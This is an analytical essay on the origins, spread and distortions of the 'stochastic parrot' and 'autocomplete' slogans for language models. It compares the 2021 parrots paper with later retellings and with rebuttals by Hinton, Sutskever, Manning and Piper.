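The American Dialect Society, whose members include linguists and lexicographers, voted on its words of 2023 in early January 2024. It received so many AI-related nominations that it created a special category for them. In the first round of that category, "ChatGPT" led "stochastic parrot" by 111 votes to 106, with "prompt engineer", "hallucination" and "LLM" well behind. "Stochastic parrot" won the run-off by 147 to 130. It was also nominated for overall word of the year, which "enshittification" won, but came fourth in the first two rounds with 37 and then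 52 votes.

The American Dialect Society (2024) defined the winning term, "stochastic parrot", as a "large language model that can generate plausible synthetic text without having any understanding". The definition covers the paper's claim about language but none of its other subjects, which is natural enough for a dictionary-style entry.

The vote is limited evidence that "stochastic parrot" was popular. The society says that its members vote in fun, and a little under 280 people voted in each round, at an event held alongside the annual meeting of the Linguistic Society of America. Bender, a linguist, was in the room and spoke about the phrase. The vote is better evidence of timing. A nominee doesn't have to be new, but it must be newly prominent in the past year, so these voters thought the phrase became prominent in 2023 rather than in 2021.

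Ben Zimmer, who chairs the society's New Words Committee, wrote about the result in The Wall Street Journal two weeks later. Language Log's *Stochastic popinjay and Perso-Arabic art / adab* quotes him as reporting that people often credit the phrase to other researchers, all of them men, and that some take it as a slur against AI.

### Citations and titles

Bender and Costello write that the paper had "over 8,000 citations" at the time of writing, but they don't name a database or an exact date. That is a very large number for a paper with no experiments. The count doesn't show how many researchers cited the paper for its claim about understanding. They could also have cited it for its discussion of the energy used in training or of undocumented data, or to disagree with it.

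The phrase also appears in the titles of other papers. *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder* (2025) puts the number at "dozens", citing a Google Scholar search. By then the phrase had become the name of an effect that researchers could look for. The paper tests whether models that can describe a concept such as gravity in words also recognise it in an abstract grid of cells, and calls the gap between these abilities "the stochastic parrot phenomenon".

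Nobody seems to have measured how often journalists or researchers use either slogan, or sorted citations of the parrots paper by what the citing author took from it. The sorting would be fairly easy to do with a random sample of a few hundred citing papers. Until somebody does it, claims such as "the paper is mostly cited for its metaphor" are guesses.

"Stochastic parrots" was still in use, and still disputed, in 2026. *Contra Literacy-Laundering* (Guest, 2026) describes critics of language models as split between those who use the metaphor to counter hype and those who revise their criticism as the models improve. *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of 'Useful' AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) plays on the phrase and urges critics to admit that the systems are advancing. By October, Salvaggio was calling the analogy "increasingly contested" in *🎯🦜*, a close reading of the original passage.

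### The "autocomplete" phrases

It is unclear who first called a language model "autocomplete on steroids", "glorified autocomplete" or "spicy autocomplete". Anybody with a phone could easily make the comparison, so several people may well have come up with it independently.

The uses that can be dated with confidence are late. In 2026, Lambert used the comparison to teach, and Lin and Piper argued against it. Their texts show that the phrases were common by then, but not where the phrases came from.

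The wording gives some indication of the speaker's intent. Someone who says "autocomplete on steroids" concedes that the system is far more powerful than a phone keyboard. "Glorified autocomplete" implies that the difference is mostly presentation, and "spicy autocomplete" is simply mocking.

The underlying idea also spreads without any of these labels, as an explanation of how models work. Weil's profile describes models as using patterns in text to guess the next word. Robert Farrow, a philosopher who took part in the 2024 interview with Bender, recalled explaining next-word prediction to one of his former professors, who joked that he thinks in much the same way. Bender, who coined "stochastic parrots", made the same kind of argument in the interview when she said that a model is "always just working with" what a likely next word is. By then the two slogans had largely merged, even for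 her.

### Why people repeated them

The dispute at Google seems to have made the paper widely known. Thousands of people signed the petition, and newspapers in several countries covered the dismissals. But if the dispute had been enough to spread the phrase, more of the early headlines would probably have mentioned parrots. The dates fit better with a longer process, in which the dispute made the paper famous and people began using the phrase later, when they had chatbots to apply it to.

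Bender has also said that she and her co-authors chose the metaphor to "make vivid" the idea that a language model produces only the form of language. They liked it enough to put it in the title, with an emoji. As a result, every paper that cites theirs prints "Stochastic Parrots" in its list of references, whatever the citation is for.

Bender also co-wrote the octopus paper, which contains the fuller argument and an equally memorable animal, but Weil calls the parrot the more famous of the two. The octopus isn't in its paper's title, and nobody lost a job over that paper. Either difference could explain the parrot's greater fame, but two papers are too few to separate their effects.

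Opponents also helped spread "stochastic parrots". Bender says that people deeply invested in AI heard the phrase as an insult to the machines, and that some then began using it to insult other people.

The rest of this account is conjecture. "To parrot" has meant repeating without understanding for centuries, so a listener can grasp the argument's conclusion without hearing the argument. "Stochastic" probably contributes less, since Bender herself remarks that people don't really know what it means, although it may make the phrase sound technical. "Autocomplete" needs even less explanation, because most people have seen their phone suggest a silly next word, so the comparison feels like something they have checked for themselves.

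## What changed between the papers and the slogans

This section compares the parrots paper with four different kinds of retelling: a magazine article, a philosophy paper, a position paper by AI researchers and an encyclopaedia entry. These were not chosen at random, so they can show that a change has happened but not how common it is.

### Four retellings and their source

The magazine article, Tyler Austin Harper's "What Happens When People Don't Understand How AI Works" (The Atlantic, June 6, 2025), discusses two books critical of the AI industry. Bender co-wrote one of them, *The AI Con*, so Harper may be drawing on her later writing as much as on the 2021 paper. The blog post *ai and the man behind the curtain* quotes the passage in which he calls language models "impressive probability gadgets". He also writes that they work "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses"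 about the next word. Harper is contrasting probability with thinking, whereas the definition in the parrots paper contrasts it with "reference to meaning".

The philosophers Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take the core of the parrots argument to be that language models are "trained solely to predict the next word in a sequence" and comprehend nothing. They treat the models' lack of any contact with the world as a separate challenge, which they credit to Bender and Koller. But the parrots paper relies on Bender and Koller for its general claim that language models don't understand. Without the premise about contact with the world, the argument only infers what a model can't represent from what it was trained to do, which is weaker than the argument Bender and her co-authors made.

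In *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI*, Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial (2025) look for a middle position between the parrots paper and claims of advanced machine reasoning. They summarise the parrots paper as suggesting that models "merely generate the next most likely token". Before criticising anything, they agree with its warning that models pick up biases from web text.

A March 2026 copy of Wikipedia's entry *Stochastic parrot* defines the term as a metaphor for systems that "statistically mimic text without real understanding". It also lists environmental impact, financial costs, hidden biases and the potential for deception. This short entry covers more of the paper's subjects than either of the two research papers does.

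The four questions about systems, understanding, kind of claim and conclusion give different answers for each text.

| Text | Systems covered | What "understanding" involves | Kind of claim | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* | Models trained to predict strings | Linking expressions to what speakers intend | Mostly a definition | Weigh costs and risks before building larger models |
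| Harper | Large language models, chatbots included | Thinking, feeling, being smart as people are | Mostly a definition | Companies are selling AI as something it isn't |
| Goldstein and Levinstein | Models such as ChatGPT | Representing the world internally | A claim that evidence can refute | The parrots argument fails |
| Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues | Base models and instruction-tuned models, separately | Explaining, classifying, comparing | A claim that evidence can refute | Models do more than parrot, but don't reason at a high level |
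| *Stochastic parrot* | Large language models | Not defined | A definition | The models carry several dangers |

The two research papers aim to test the claim, so they treat it as something an experiment could refute. Harper writes that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, which doesn't allow for a test.

### From language models to all AI

All four retellings are about language models, but headlines and arguments against the critics often refer to AI in general. Harper writes about language models, but his article is titled as an account of how AI works, and the digest site Briefly titled its summary *Artificial Intelligence Is Not Intelligent*. Piper, replying in The Argument, attacks the idea that "all AIs" do nothing but mimic, parrot or predict the next word.

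The parrots paper defines the phrase in terms of language models, and its examples are systems that process text. Bender has also corrected the mistake of applying it to all AI, in an interview with Gwendolyn Rak for IEEE Spectrum in June 2026. According to AInauten's summary, *Emily Bender Sets the Record Straight on "Stochastic Parrots"*, she said the phrase was only ever a label for large language models that generate synthetic text.

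This fits her other writing. In the encyclopedia article she finished in January 2026, Bender argues that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her examples include systems that calculate protein shapes, choose chess moves, transcribe speech, recommend products and match photographs of faces. On this view, "AI is a stochastic parrot" is wrong because it applies the phrase to systems that don't produce language and treats a marketing term as the name of one thing.

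### From base models to chatbots

It is harder to say whether "stochastic parrots" covers a chatbot that has been through post-training, because Bender and her co-authors wrote before such chatbots were available but made no exception for later models.

Goldstein and Levinstein lose the distinction when they retell the parrots argument. Early in their paper, they describe a second phase of training, in which people or other AI systems rate a model's answers. They later report the parrots argument as a claim that models are trained "solely" to predict the next word, and apply it to ChatGPT. "Solely" was accurate for GPT-3, but by their own description it is inaccurate for ChatGPT. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues are more careful to separate the two stages of training. They describe what a base model can do when it sees a few examples, then argue separately that instruction tuning lets a model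 do similar things without the examples.

Salvaggio notes that Bender and Mitchell, who co-wrote the paper, both published updates in 2026. The two don't clearly agree. Mitchell denies in her title that AI is a stochastic parrot, and in the post she distinguishes AI systems, which she says aren't parrots, from the language models inside them. Bender still applies the original claim to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini by name. Their positions may be compatible if Bender means the model inside each product, but someone who reads only Bender has good reason to think the claim covers the whole product.

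In *on flocks*, a post in his newsletter Cybernetic Forests, Salvaggio describes seeing a diagram of how the agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, work together. He writes that he is stepping back from the parrot framing for agentic systems, in which models carry out tasks in several steps, and that he prefers his own term, "stochastic flocks". This narrowing is sensible whether or not the parrot framing fits a single model's text, because the 2021 definition didn't cover several models passing work to one another.

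### From meaning to understanding in general

Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what speakers intend by them. Harper claims that language models lack much more than this. He writes that they are not "emotionally intelligent or smart in any meaningful or recognizably human sense", and that they "do not think and feel". Emotion and general intelligence are separate questions, which an argument about learning from text alone doesn't settle. For example, a system could fail to recover a speaker's intent and still be good at planning a delivery route.

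Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, who published their paper shortly before Harper's article, are also sceptics of a kind, but they hold that language models do understand. They use the word as it is defined in a scale of educational goals with six levels, from remembering up to creating, and they warn readers not to take these terms in their everyday senses. Understanding is the second level and includes summarising, classifying and explaining. The third is applying what one has learned to new material, which they thought models couldn't do. Results such as Rethlas's counterexample have since made that limit hard to defend. Two sceptics can therefore disagree about whether models understand anything without necessarily disagreeing about any fact.

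When a technical term looks like ordinary words, readers can misunderstand it without noticing. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) says that legal scholars had taken "pre-training" to mean preparing the data before any training began, while computer scientists mean the first stage of training itself. The participants discovered such mismatches only by talking to each other, and readers of an article can't do that with its author.

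Goldstein and Levinstein make a small change of this sort when they quote Bender and Koller's prediction that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They add "for intelligence" in square brackets after "test". The original doesn't specify the test, so readers have to supply something, but Bender and Koller's conclusion is about learning meaning, which is much narrower than intelligence.

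The wording of the parrots paper partly encouraged this change. Its flat statement that "no actual language understanding is taking place" reads like ordinary English, and the careful definition of meaning is in the octopus paper, which far fewer people have heard of. But neither paper gives readers a reason to extend the claim to feelings.

### From "trained to predict" to "only predicts"

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues offer a short refutation of the claim that models merely produce the likeliest next token. They give a base model this prompt:

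1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =

The model infers from two examples that it should add the numbers and then add one more, so it completes "8 + 3 =" with 12. They write that the most likely next token is almost certainly 11, so the claim is "demonstrably false".

The example is good evidence that models can pick up a rule from a prompt, but it doesn't refute next-token prediction. A model predicts from everything in its input, including the two odd sums, and given that input, 12 very probably is the most likely next token. The example does refute the claim that the model looks only at the last few symbols, as an n-gram model does.

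Bender and her co-authors wrote that a model combines linguistic forms according to probabilistic information, not that it produces the most likely token. A program that draws from a model's probabilities often picks a token other than the likeliest. The word "merely" is a fairer summary, since the paper denies that models use anything besides information about forms.

Harper's sentence about guesses fairly describes the output step, but "not by thinking" is a further claim about what happens inside the model. The blogger who quotes him calls the account of statistically chained words an oversimplification, but also says it quickly gets at the heart of the matter. Many readers probably treat the phrase the same way, as inaccurate in detail but right on the main point.

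Bender also moves from a claim about the training task to a claim about everything a model learns. In her slides for a lecture at Harvey Mudd College in November 2024, she writes that the only thing a large language model "learns" is which letters and punctuation are likely to come next. Bender (2025) summarises the octopus story in similar terms, saying that when an intelligent learner has access only to form, "all that is learned is patterns in form".

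The claim that language models learn only patterns in form might be true in a sense too broad to be interesting. Even if a model has to keep track of the forces in a physics problem to complete it correctly, one can still call what it learned a pattern in form. The narrower claim that models track only spellings is an empirical one about their internals, and the training task alone can't establish it. So critics of the slogans who attack the claim that models "only predict" are responding to something the paper's lead author has said, not just to a careless journalist's version of it.

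### From recombining text to repeating it

Goldstein and Levinstein report that, on the parrots view, models "simply reproduce patterns from their training data". This is different from reproducing text, since someone who writes a new limerick reproduces a pattern of rhyme and metre without copying any line. Goldstein and Levinstein treat memorisation, the idea that models store and return answers, as a separate challenge and don't attribute it to Bender. Harper's "mimic and mirror" is closer to a claim of repetition, and that claim is explicit in headlines about parrots that "repeat without understanding".

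The parrots paper did a lot to encourage the impression that language models copy text. Parrots are known for repeating what they hear, and the paper describes a model as stitching together sequences that it "has observed" in its training data. One of the paper's authors has since written that language models "are not designed for verbatim playback of text". In her account, a model parrots smaller spans of text that plausibly continue what came before. This corrects the impression of copying, but it makes "parroting" a strange word for the process, since anyone who writes English reuses short spans too.

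Researchers can measure whether a model has repeated a given passage. Cooper and colleagues explain that "memorization" in machine learning means that a model has encoded details of its training data in a way that lets it generate close copies. People outside the field often use the word more broadly, for example when they say that an image generator has "memorized" an artist's style, which isn't what researchers are measuring. The word also suggests an effort, like that of an actor learning a script, but developers don't train a model any differently on the passages it ends up memorizing.

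Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues use "stochastic parroting" for something a model does some of the time. They argue that when a task closely resembles the training data, memory is enough and the model is in effect parroting, but that it extrapolates when the prompt points it towards something less familiar. Under the 2021 definition, by contrast, a model is a parrot whatever it outputs. Their usage is better suited to experiments, because it allows parroting to be more or less common in different models and tasks.

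### From a warning about harm to a verdict on usefulness

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" uses the lack of meaning in language models' text to argue that fluent text can do harm when readers trust it too much. That argument doesn't imply that the text is useless.

Harper kept this distinction in his article. He writes, as quoted in Briefly, that calling AI a con doesn't mean the technology has no use or won't transform the world. Yet according to Piper, he later promoted the same article as a rebuttal to the claim that AI will soon transform employment. If so, he was using the article to support a conclusion it had explicitly left open.

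Bender's own statements differ a good deal in strength. In a lecture to doctors, Bender asked when, "if ever", synthetic text is safe, appropriate and desirable, and tested particular medical uses against a list of criteria. This is close to the method of the 2021 paper. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna make a much broader claim in *What AI Is Really Doing to Your Job, Your Brain, and the Planet*, a summary of their book *The AI Con*. They write that chatbots "cannot perform the range of functions they purportedly fulfill" and that companies design them to impress us.

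That last claim could be right about plenty of products, since companies do oversell them. But we have to check a chatbot's results to know whether it can draft a contract or find a bug. An account of how people read meaning into text explains why they might overrate a bad draft, but it isn't evidence that the draft is bad.

The change also bothers people who accept much of the original paper. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues endorse its argument about bias, but worry that dismissing language models as parrots could slow their adoption where they would help.

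### Right answers by chance

Bender made the strongest of her later statements in the Harvey Mudd lecture, "Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot". According to The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a 'stochastic parrot'*, she told the audience that when a model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared asking a language model to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random stock answer when shaken.

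The phrase "just autocomplete" has a defensible idea behind it. A model that only continues text isn't selecting for truth, even when its answer is right, which is a good reason to check important answers. Shanahan illustrated the idea with examples about Neil Armstrong and Frodo Baggins.

But "by chance" normally means no more often than luck would allow, so the statement is false in that sense. In the cipher tests by McCoy and his co-authors, OpenAI's o1 decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers, while random guessing would decode essentially none. The Magic 8 Ball comparison also changes the meaning of "stochastic" from a weighted draw to plain randomness. In the 2021 definition, a model follows probabilities learned from an enormous amount of text, whereas a Magic 8 Ball's answer has nothing to do with the question.

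Elsewhere, Bender has corrected people who apply the phrase too widely or forget the rest of the paper. According to AInauten's summary of the Spectrum interview, she said that the metaphor was not an insult and that the paper had also covered environmental impact, bias, poor data collection and the risks of scaling. The editors of her 2025 interview, Bender and colleagues, similarly describe the parrot as a metaphor for a large language model, from a paper on the harms of such models. She has kept the claim that the systems produce language without understanding it, and has sometimes put it more strongly than the paper did.

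### Seven claims under one label

The LessWrong essay that questioned Mitchell's explanation of the phrase also lists seven claims that people make with it, giving each a name and a verdict. The last column of the table below compares each claim with the 2021 paper.

| Name | Claim | The essay's verdict | In the 2021 paper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markovian | A model only records which tokens tend to follow which | Refuted | No, though "stitching together" sounds like it |
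| Unreasoning | A model lacks the internal operations that reasoning needs | Increasingly hard to defend | Not directly: the paper denies meaning and a model of the world |
| Optimization-artifact | Apparent skill is a brittle by-product of training | Weakening | Partly, in the evidence about spurious cues |
| Frozen knowledge | A model can't revise its beliefs after training | Fails | No, apart from a worry about outdated views |
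| Social-normative | A model can't answer for its statements, so it takes no part in giving reasons | Valid on one view of reasoning | Yes, as a point about accountability |
| Teleological | A model has no goals of its own | Refuted, if it is an empirical claim | Partly: the paper denies communicative intent |
| Spiritual | A model lacks some extra ingredient, such as a soul or consciousness | Impossible to refute | No |

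Separating the claims is useful because different evidence bears on each. An experiment on a model's internals could count against the Markovian version but would not affect the social-normative one. If a company accepted legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements, that might weaken the social-normative version without any change to the model.

Some of the details are shakier. The essay takes the definition's "stitching together" to describe a Markov chain, a process in which the next step depends only on the current state. One commenter objects that the paper itself describes big steps from n-gram models to the networks behind GPT-3, so its authors plainly knew the two were different. The label "Markov chain" can also mislead, because any model that reads a limited stretch of text is formally a Markov chain if the "state" is that entire stretch. The essay refutes the idea of a stored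 table of frequencies, and simple arithmetic is enough to do that. With 50,000 possible tokens, a table covering every context of ten tokens would need 50,000¹⁰ rows, or about 10⁴⁷.

As Goldstein and Levinstein note, researchers showed in 2020 that GPT-3 could learn from examples in a prompt, and the parrots paper discusses GPT-3. The essay also gets this date wrong when it excuses Bender and her co-authors for overlooking the ability on the grounds that the evidence came later.

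A bigger problem is that the list has no entry for grounding, the link between language and something outside it, as the same commenter points out. Grounding is the subject of the octopus story. A reader could go through all seven verdicts without finding the paper's main reason for its best-known claim.

### Whether critics move between the claims

The essay's most serious charge is that critics who lose the argument over one version can shift to another "without acknowledging the move". Its author allows that they may not do this deliberately. The essay also uses AI researcher Andrew Critch's term "conflationary alliance" for a group whose members agree on a phrase but mean different things by it.

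People with different objections to language models use the same slogans. Harper means that models don't think or feel, Bender means that they have no access to meaning, and others mean that nobody is accountable for what models write. The essay also describes differences among the paper's own authors. Bender and Hanna call language models "nothing more than souped-up autocomplete", while Mitchell has argued on safety grounds against building fully autonomous AI agents, and so assumes that such agents would be quite capable.

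But differences between critics aren't evidence that any of them changed their claims. That would require a critic who made one claim, met evidence against it, and then made another without acknowledging the change. The essay offers no clear case. One of its main examples, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, even counts against the charge. Marcus has said that the phrase "vividly captures something real", but he also once put the chance that current methods would fail to reach human-level general AI at about 90%, a forecast that events can prove wrong.

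Mitchell's 2026 post doesn't fit the charge well either, because she narrowed the claim openly, in the post's title. Critics can reasonably doubt that the 2021 paper limited its claim in the same way.

In 2020 Bender and Koller predicted that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals", and later models completed it. By 2024 Bender was telling audiences that correct answers come about by chance, a claim that no number of correct answers could disprove. One commenter sees a general trend in which sceptics who once made predictions now rely on definitions.

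But Bender was already calling it a category error in 2020 to say that a system trained only on form understands meaning, so the dates don't quite support the idea that she retreated to a claim no test can refute. She made that claim alongside a prediction that tests later refuted, then dropped the prediction and kept the definition. A fairer complaint is that people who heard only the later lectures would not have learned that she had made a prediction, or that it had failed.

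## How proponents answer the slogans

People who defend language models against the slogans usually argue that people are predictors too, that predicting well requires understanding, that companies now train models to do more than predict, or that the models' achievements are enough to prove the slogans wrong. Any of these replies can rebut "just autocomplete" without answering the arguments in the octopus and parrots papers.

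Scholars of argument have names for rebuttals that miss in this way. Someone who attacks a straw man refutes a position that no relevant opponent holds. In "Two Forms of the Straw Man" (2006), the philosophers Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin describe another form, the weak man, in which the critic refutes a poor version of the opposing case that somebody does hold, as if it were the best version. Suppose a columnist writes that chatbots copy every sentence from the web. It is fair to correct the columnist, but anyone who concludes from the correction that Bender and Koller were wrong about meaning has used the columnist as a weak man.

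### "And so r u"

On December 4, 2022, four days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil that people make this comparison "ridiculously frequently". She thinks they want so badly for language models to be intelligent that they lower their estimate of themselves to match the models.

Altman's tweet is false if read literally. A stochastic parrot, as defined in 2021, produces language without any reference to meaning, and Altman clearly meant something by his tweet, even if he was only teasing.

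Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's models, has made a better argument from the same comparison. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton*, he describes how a word comes to a writer halfway through a sentence because it fits, though the writer can't really say why. You might call this autocomplete, Hinton says, but it draws on "more or less everything you ever learned". If people choose words this way and also understand them, choosing one word after another doesn't rule out understanding.

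Hinton's account of writing is a good answer to "just autocomplete", which treats the way a model writes as a reason to deny that it understands, but it doesn't address Bender and Koller's argument, which rests on the training data. A person who has eaten a coconut and a model that has only processed the word might both pick "coconut" by prediction, but they would have learned the word in very different ways. Hinton's account is also partly introspection, and he warns that the stories writers tell about their choices are only partly true.

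Bender's reply doesn't address Hinton's version either. In slides for an April 2025 lecture, she opens a discussion of dehumanisation with the question "But how do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She defines dehumanisation as failing to perceive another person as fully human, or acting in a way that expresses this. She quotes two critics of the comparison between brains and computers, who object that it gives the mind "less complexity than is owed, and the computer more wisdom than is due". This is a reasonable ethical objection to how people use the comparison. But a comparison can be demeaning and still accurate in some respect, whatever people's motives for making it.

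One of Bender's examples is a 2021 blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, then at Google, who used Helen Keller's writings to argue that no particular sense is necessary for forming concepts. Bender objects that he likens Deafblind people to something patently not human. A simpler reply is that Keller learned words from a teacher who spelled them into her hand while she touched the things they named, so her case gives little support to the idea that a learner could form concepts from text alone.

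### The last page of a detective novel

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of the argument that prediction requires understanding. He made it in a conversation with Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, the day after OpenAI released GPT-4. In the transcript, Thompson's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot. On the last page, the detective gathers everyone together and is about to say the criminal's name. To predict that name, you have to have followed the clues. Sutskever concludes that a network that predicts a text better also understands it better.

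The example rests on Sutskever's theory of what training does. He calls text a "projection of the world". To predict text well, a network has to compress its statistical patterns, and he thinks the best way to do that is to represent whatever produced them, including people's hopes and motives. In *Ilya Sutskever*, a 2023 podcast interview, he told Dwarkesh Patel that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to it.

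Hinton said much the same on 60 Minutes, in CBS News' *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks of advanced AI* (2023). He agreed that chatbots are trying to predict the next word, but called it crazy to infer that they aren't intelligent. "You have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately," he said.

The argument works only if very accurate prediction requires understanding and existing models predict that accurately. The detective novel supports only the first premise. Training averages the penalty over all tokens, and most tokens are much easier to predict than the culprit's name. Suppose the novel has 100,000 tokens and eight suspects, and the name is a single token. A model that assigns the suspects equal probability receives a penalty of ln 8, or about 2.08, at that token. A model that assigns nearly all the probability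 to the culprit receives almost none. That difference lowers the average penalty across the book by only about 0.00002. A model could therefore become much better at prediction without being able to work out who the culprit is.

A model could also beat a one-in-eight guess by relying on a habit of the genre, such as clearing the obvious suspect, much as BERT relied on the word "not". The star-graph experiments by Bachmann and Nagarajan give another reason for caution, because their models predicted every step of a path correctly except the one that required working out where the path led. Sutskever's example gives a good reason to expect that training rewards understanding, but only tests of a particular model can show whether it has acquired any.

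Hinton offered one such test. He told GPT-4 that the rooms in his house were white, blue or yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted all the rooms to be white in two years. GPT-4's answer was to repaint only the blue rooms, since repainting the yellow ones would waste resources. The answer also included a warning that the colour might be off if he painted a yellow room white, which Hinton hadn't thought of. This is a sensible answer to an unusual question, but one riddle is weak evidence. And because GPT-4 had been through post-training, its success doesn't show what a model can learn from prediction alone.

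A less famous example from Sutskever's conversation with Huang is more of a problem for the octopus paper. Sutskever says that a network trained only on text, which has never "seen a single photon", will still learn that red is more similar to orange than to blue. He argues that information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, but there is a great deal of text. A person hears perhaps a billion or two words in a lifetime and so depends heavily on sight. Things that are hard to learn from a few billion words may be much easier to learn from trillions. He compares the relation between text and images to an exchange rate and rejects the idea that some things about the visible world can't be learned from text.

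If he is right about colours, form alone carries more signal than Bender and Koller's third premise allows. The network still couldn't pick out a red ball, just as the octopus couldn't recognise a coconut, but it would have learned part of what people know about red.

Christopher Manning, a computational linguist at Stanford, disputes Bender's definition of meaning. The two debated at a conference in July 2022, and Weil reports both their positions. Manning considers it too narrow to say that words get their meaning only by mapping to the world, and has proposed that a word's meaning is "simply a description of the contexts in which it appears". A language model has plenty of access to those contexts. When Weil asked him how he defines meaning, however, he said it was difficult. Unlike Altman in his tweet, Manning addresses the octopus paper's argument, but he does so by replacing its definition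 of meaning. Whether a text-only learner can learn meaning then depends largely on the definition, since it would almost certainly learn some under Manning's and could hardly learn any under Bender's.

Sutskever also comes close to defining understanding as prediction. In Stanford eCorner's *Inside OpenAI* (2023), he calls prediction "the way you operationalize understanding", meaning a measurable stand-in for it. If that is the whole test, then good predictors understand by definition, and the detective example is unnecessary.

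### What training adds after pretraining

Piper's 2026 column in The Argument answers Harper by describing how companies train chatbots. To show what a pure text predictor is like, Piper installed the base version of GPT-2 on a laptop and gave it the words "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued with "and the first president ever to resign under fire in his final year", then wrote that this invented person was elected to Congress in 1887. When Piper added a request to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 treated the request as part of the story and wrote about a Mrs. Taylor who buried the question among some old documents. A current chatbot given the same request wrote a poem beginning "In eighteen eighty, Rutherford B. Hayes". The poem wasn't good, but it answered the question correctly.

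The demonstration clearly shows the difference between a base model and an assistant, but the systems it compares differ in more than post-training. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards, and Piper admits that it is a very weak predictor. Lambert's comparison is fairer because it sets Llama 3.1 405B Base against an assistant made from it. That base model named the right president and then rambled. So post-training explains why chatbots answer the question and stop, but much of GPT-2's lack of knowledge comes from its small size.

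Piper also claims that "almost all of the intelligent behavior" of AI systems comes from work done after pretraining. Other opponents of the slogans say nearly the reverse. Sutskever told Huang that in later training "we are not teaching it new knowledge", only communicating what people want the network to be. Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, defend the models against the charge that they only predict words, but leave out post-training because evidence suggested that models learn most of their capabilities in pretraining.

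The reader who objected to Piper's column is on the opposite side of the debate from Sutskever and van Dijk's group, but agrees with them that fine-tuning shifts the distribution of predictions while almost all the information is in the base model. Sutskever and van Dijk's group made their remarks in 2023, before companies trained models like o1 to reason through problems, so the remarks don't settle how much post-training contributes now. However much it contributes, Piper can show that "trained only to predict the next word" is wrong about ChatGPT by pointing out that companies also train it to give answers people approve of.

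Tuned models still output probabilities for the next token, but that describes only how they produce text, not what they compute to do so.

Another of Piper's arguments fails. A chatbot asked for grammatical English that is very surprising in its context will produce some, and Piper asks how it could produce the unlikeliest token if all it could do was "spit out the likeliest next token". But once somebody has asked for odd words, odd words are the likely continuation, just as 12 was in the example of the odd sums.

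Piper says that "stochastic parrot" was coined for base models, when fine-tuning was in its early stages. This is a fair description of the 2021 paper, and it seriously challenges Bender, who still applies the claim to ChatGPT and Claude. But training a model to please raters doesn't obviously give it communicative intent, so Piper's account of training doesn't answer the claim that models lack it.

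### Pointing at results

Piper's second argument in The Argument is about what the systems do. Piper asked Claude for a base model that would run easily on the laptop, and Claude installed GPT-2 within five minutes. In another tab, Claude was modifying a video game for Piper. When the game crashed, Piper told Claude that a screenshot of the error message was on the desktop. Claude found the screenshot, read the message and fixed the fault, and the game ran.

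The writer Dan Kagan-Kans has also answered critics on the political left by pointing to what AI can do. Piper remarks that socialists mostly regard AI as hype, except those with data-analysis jobs.

Results like these count against any claim that language models can't do demanding work, including Harper's statement that they aren't smart in any recognisably human sense. He could reply that by "smart" he means something that requires consciousness. Piper anticipates this and asks why, in that case, Harper mentions token prediction at all. The question is a good one, because how a model produces its words would then be irrelevant. Piper also concedes that displaying some aspect of intelligence might not be the same as having it.

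Piper is less convincing in answering the claim that intelligence requires a body that can move around and explore. Piper's counterexample, Stephen Hawking, works against the claim as stated. But Hawking learned to speak as a child who could run about and pick things up, and lost the use of his body as an adult. His case leaves open whether a learner needs contact with the world to acquire language, which is the question at issue in the octopus story.

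Some of Piper's readers responded to the results Piper cited with results of their own. One had used Claude to add a major feature to a program and spent so long on subtle bugs that it was at best no faster than working alone. This reader asked where the flood of software was if AI is so good at writing it. This is the right kind of objection to an argument from performance, but such objections go out of date quickly. For example, Rethlas's counterexample in mathematics is hard to dismiss as routine work.

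Successes like these can be evidence against Bender and Koller's predictions of specific failures, but they are weaker evidence against the parrots paper, which predicted that models would keep beating benchmarks.

Harper made the claims that Piper attacks, so Piper's reply to him is neither a straw man nor a weak man. But its last line goes too far in saying there are "no reasons for me to hear the words 'stochastic parrot' ever again". The paper that introduced the phrase also warned about undocumented training data and about fluent text that nobody is accountable for. A chatbot that can repair a video game may still have both problems, and readers are more likely to trust its mistakes. Another commenter saw people overreach in the other direction by treating the failure of the parrot thesis as evidence that superintelligence is five or ten years away. Piper also rejects that inference,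 and says that nobody has to become an AI booster to admit that models do more than predict.

### Two attacks on Murray Shanahan

At least two academic papers attribute a reductive view of language models to Shanahan. His own text supports some of their description, but not its main point.

Van Dijk and colleagues list three points that critics of language models often make. One is that "all LLMs can do is next word prediction", and their main example of a critic who makes this point is Shanahan. They imagine giving a model the words "The capital city of the Netherlands is". They read Shanahan as holding that we are actually asking which word is most likely to come next, that "this is all there is to it", and that we shouldn't speak of the model's knowledge of places.

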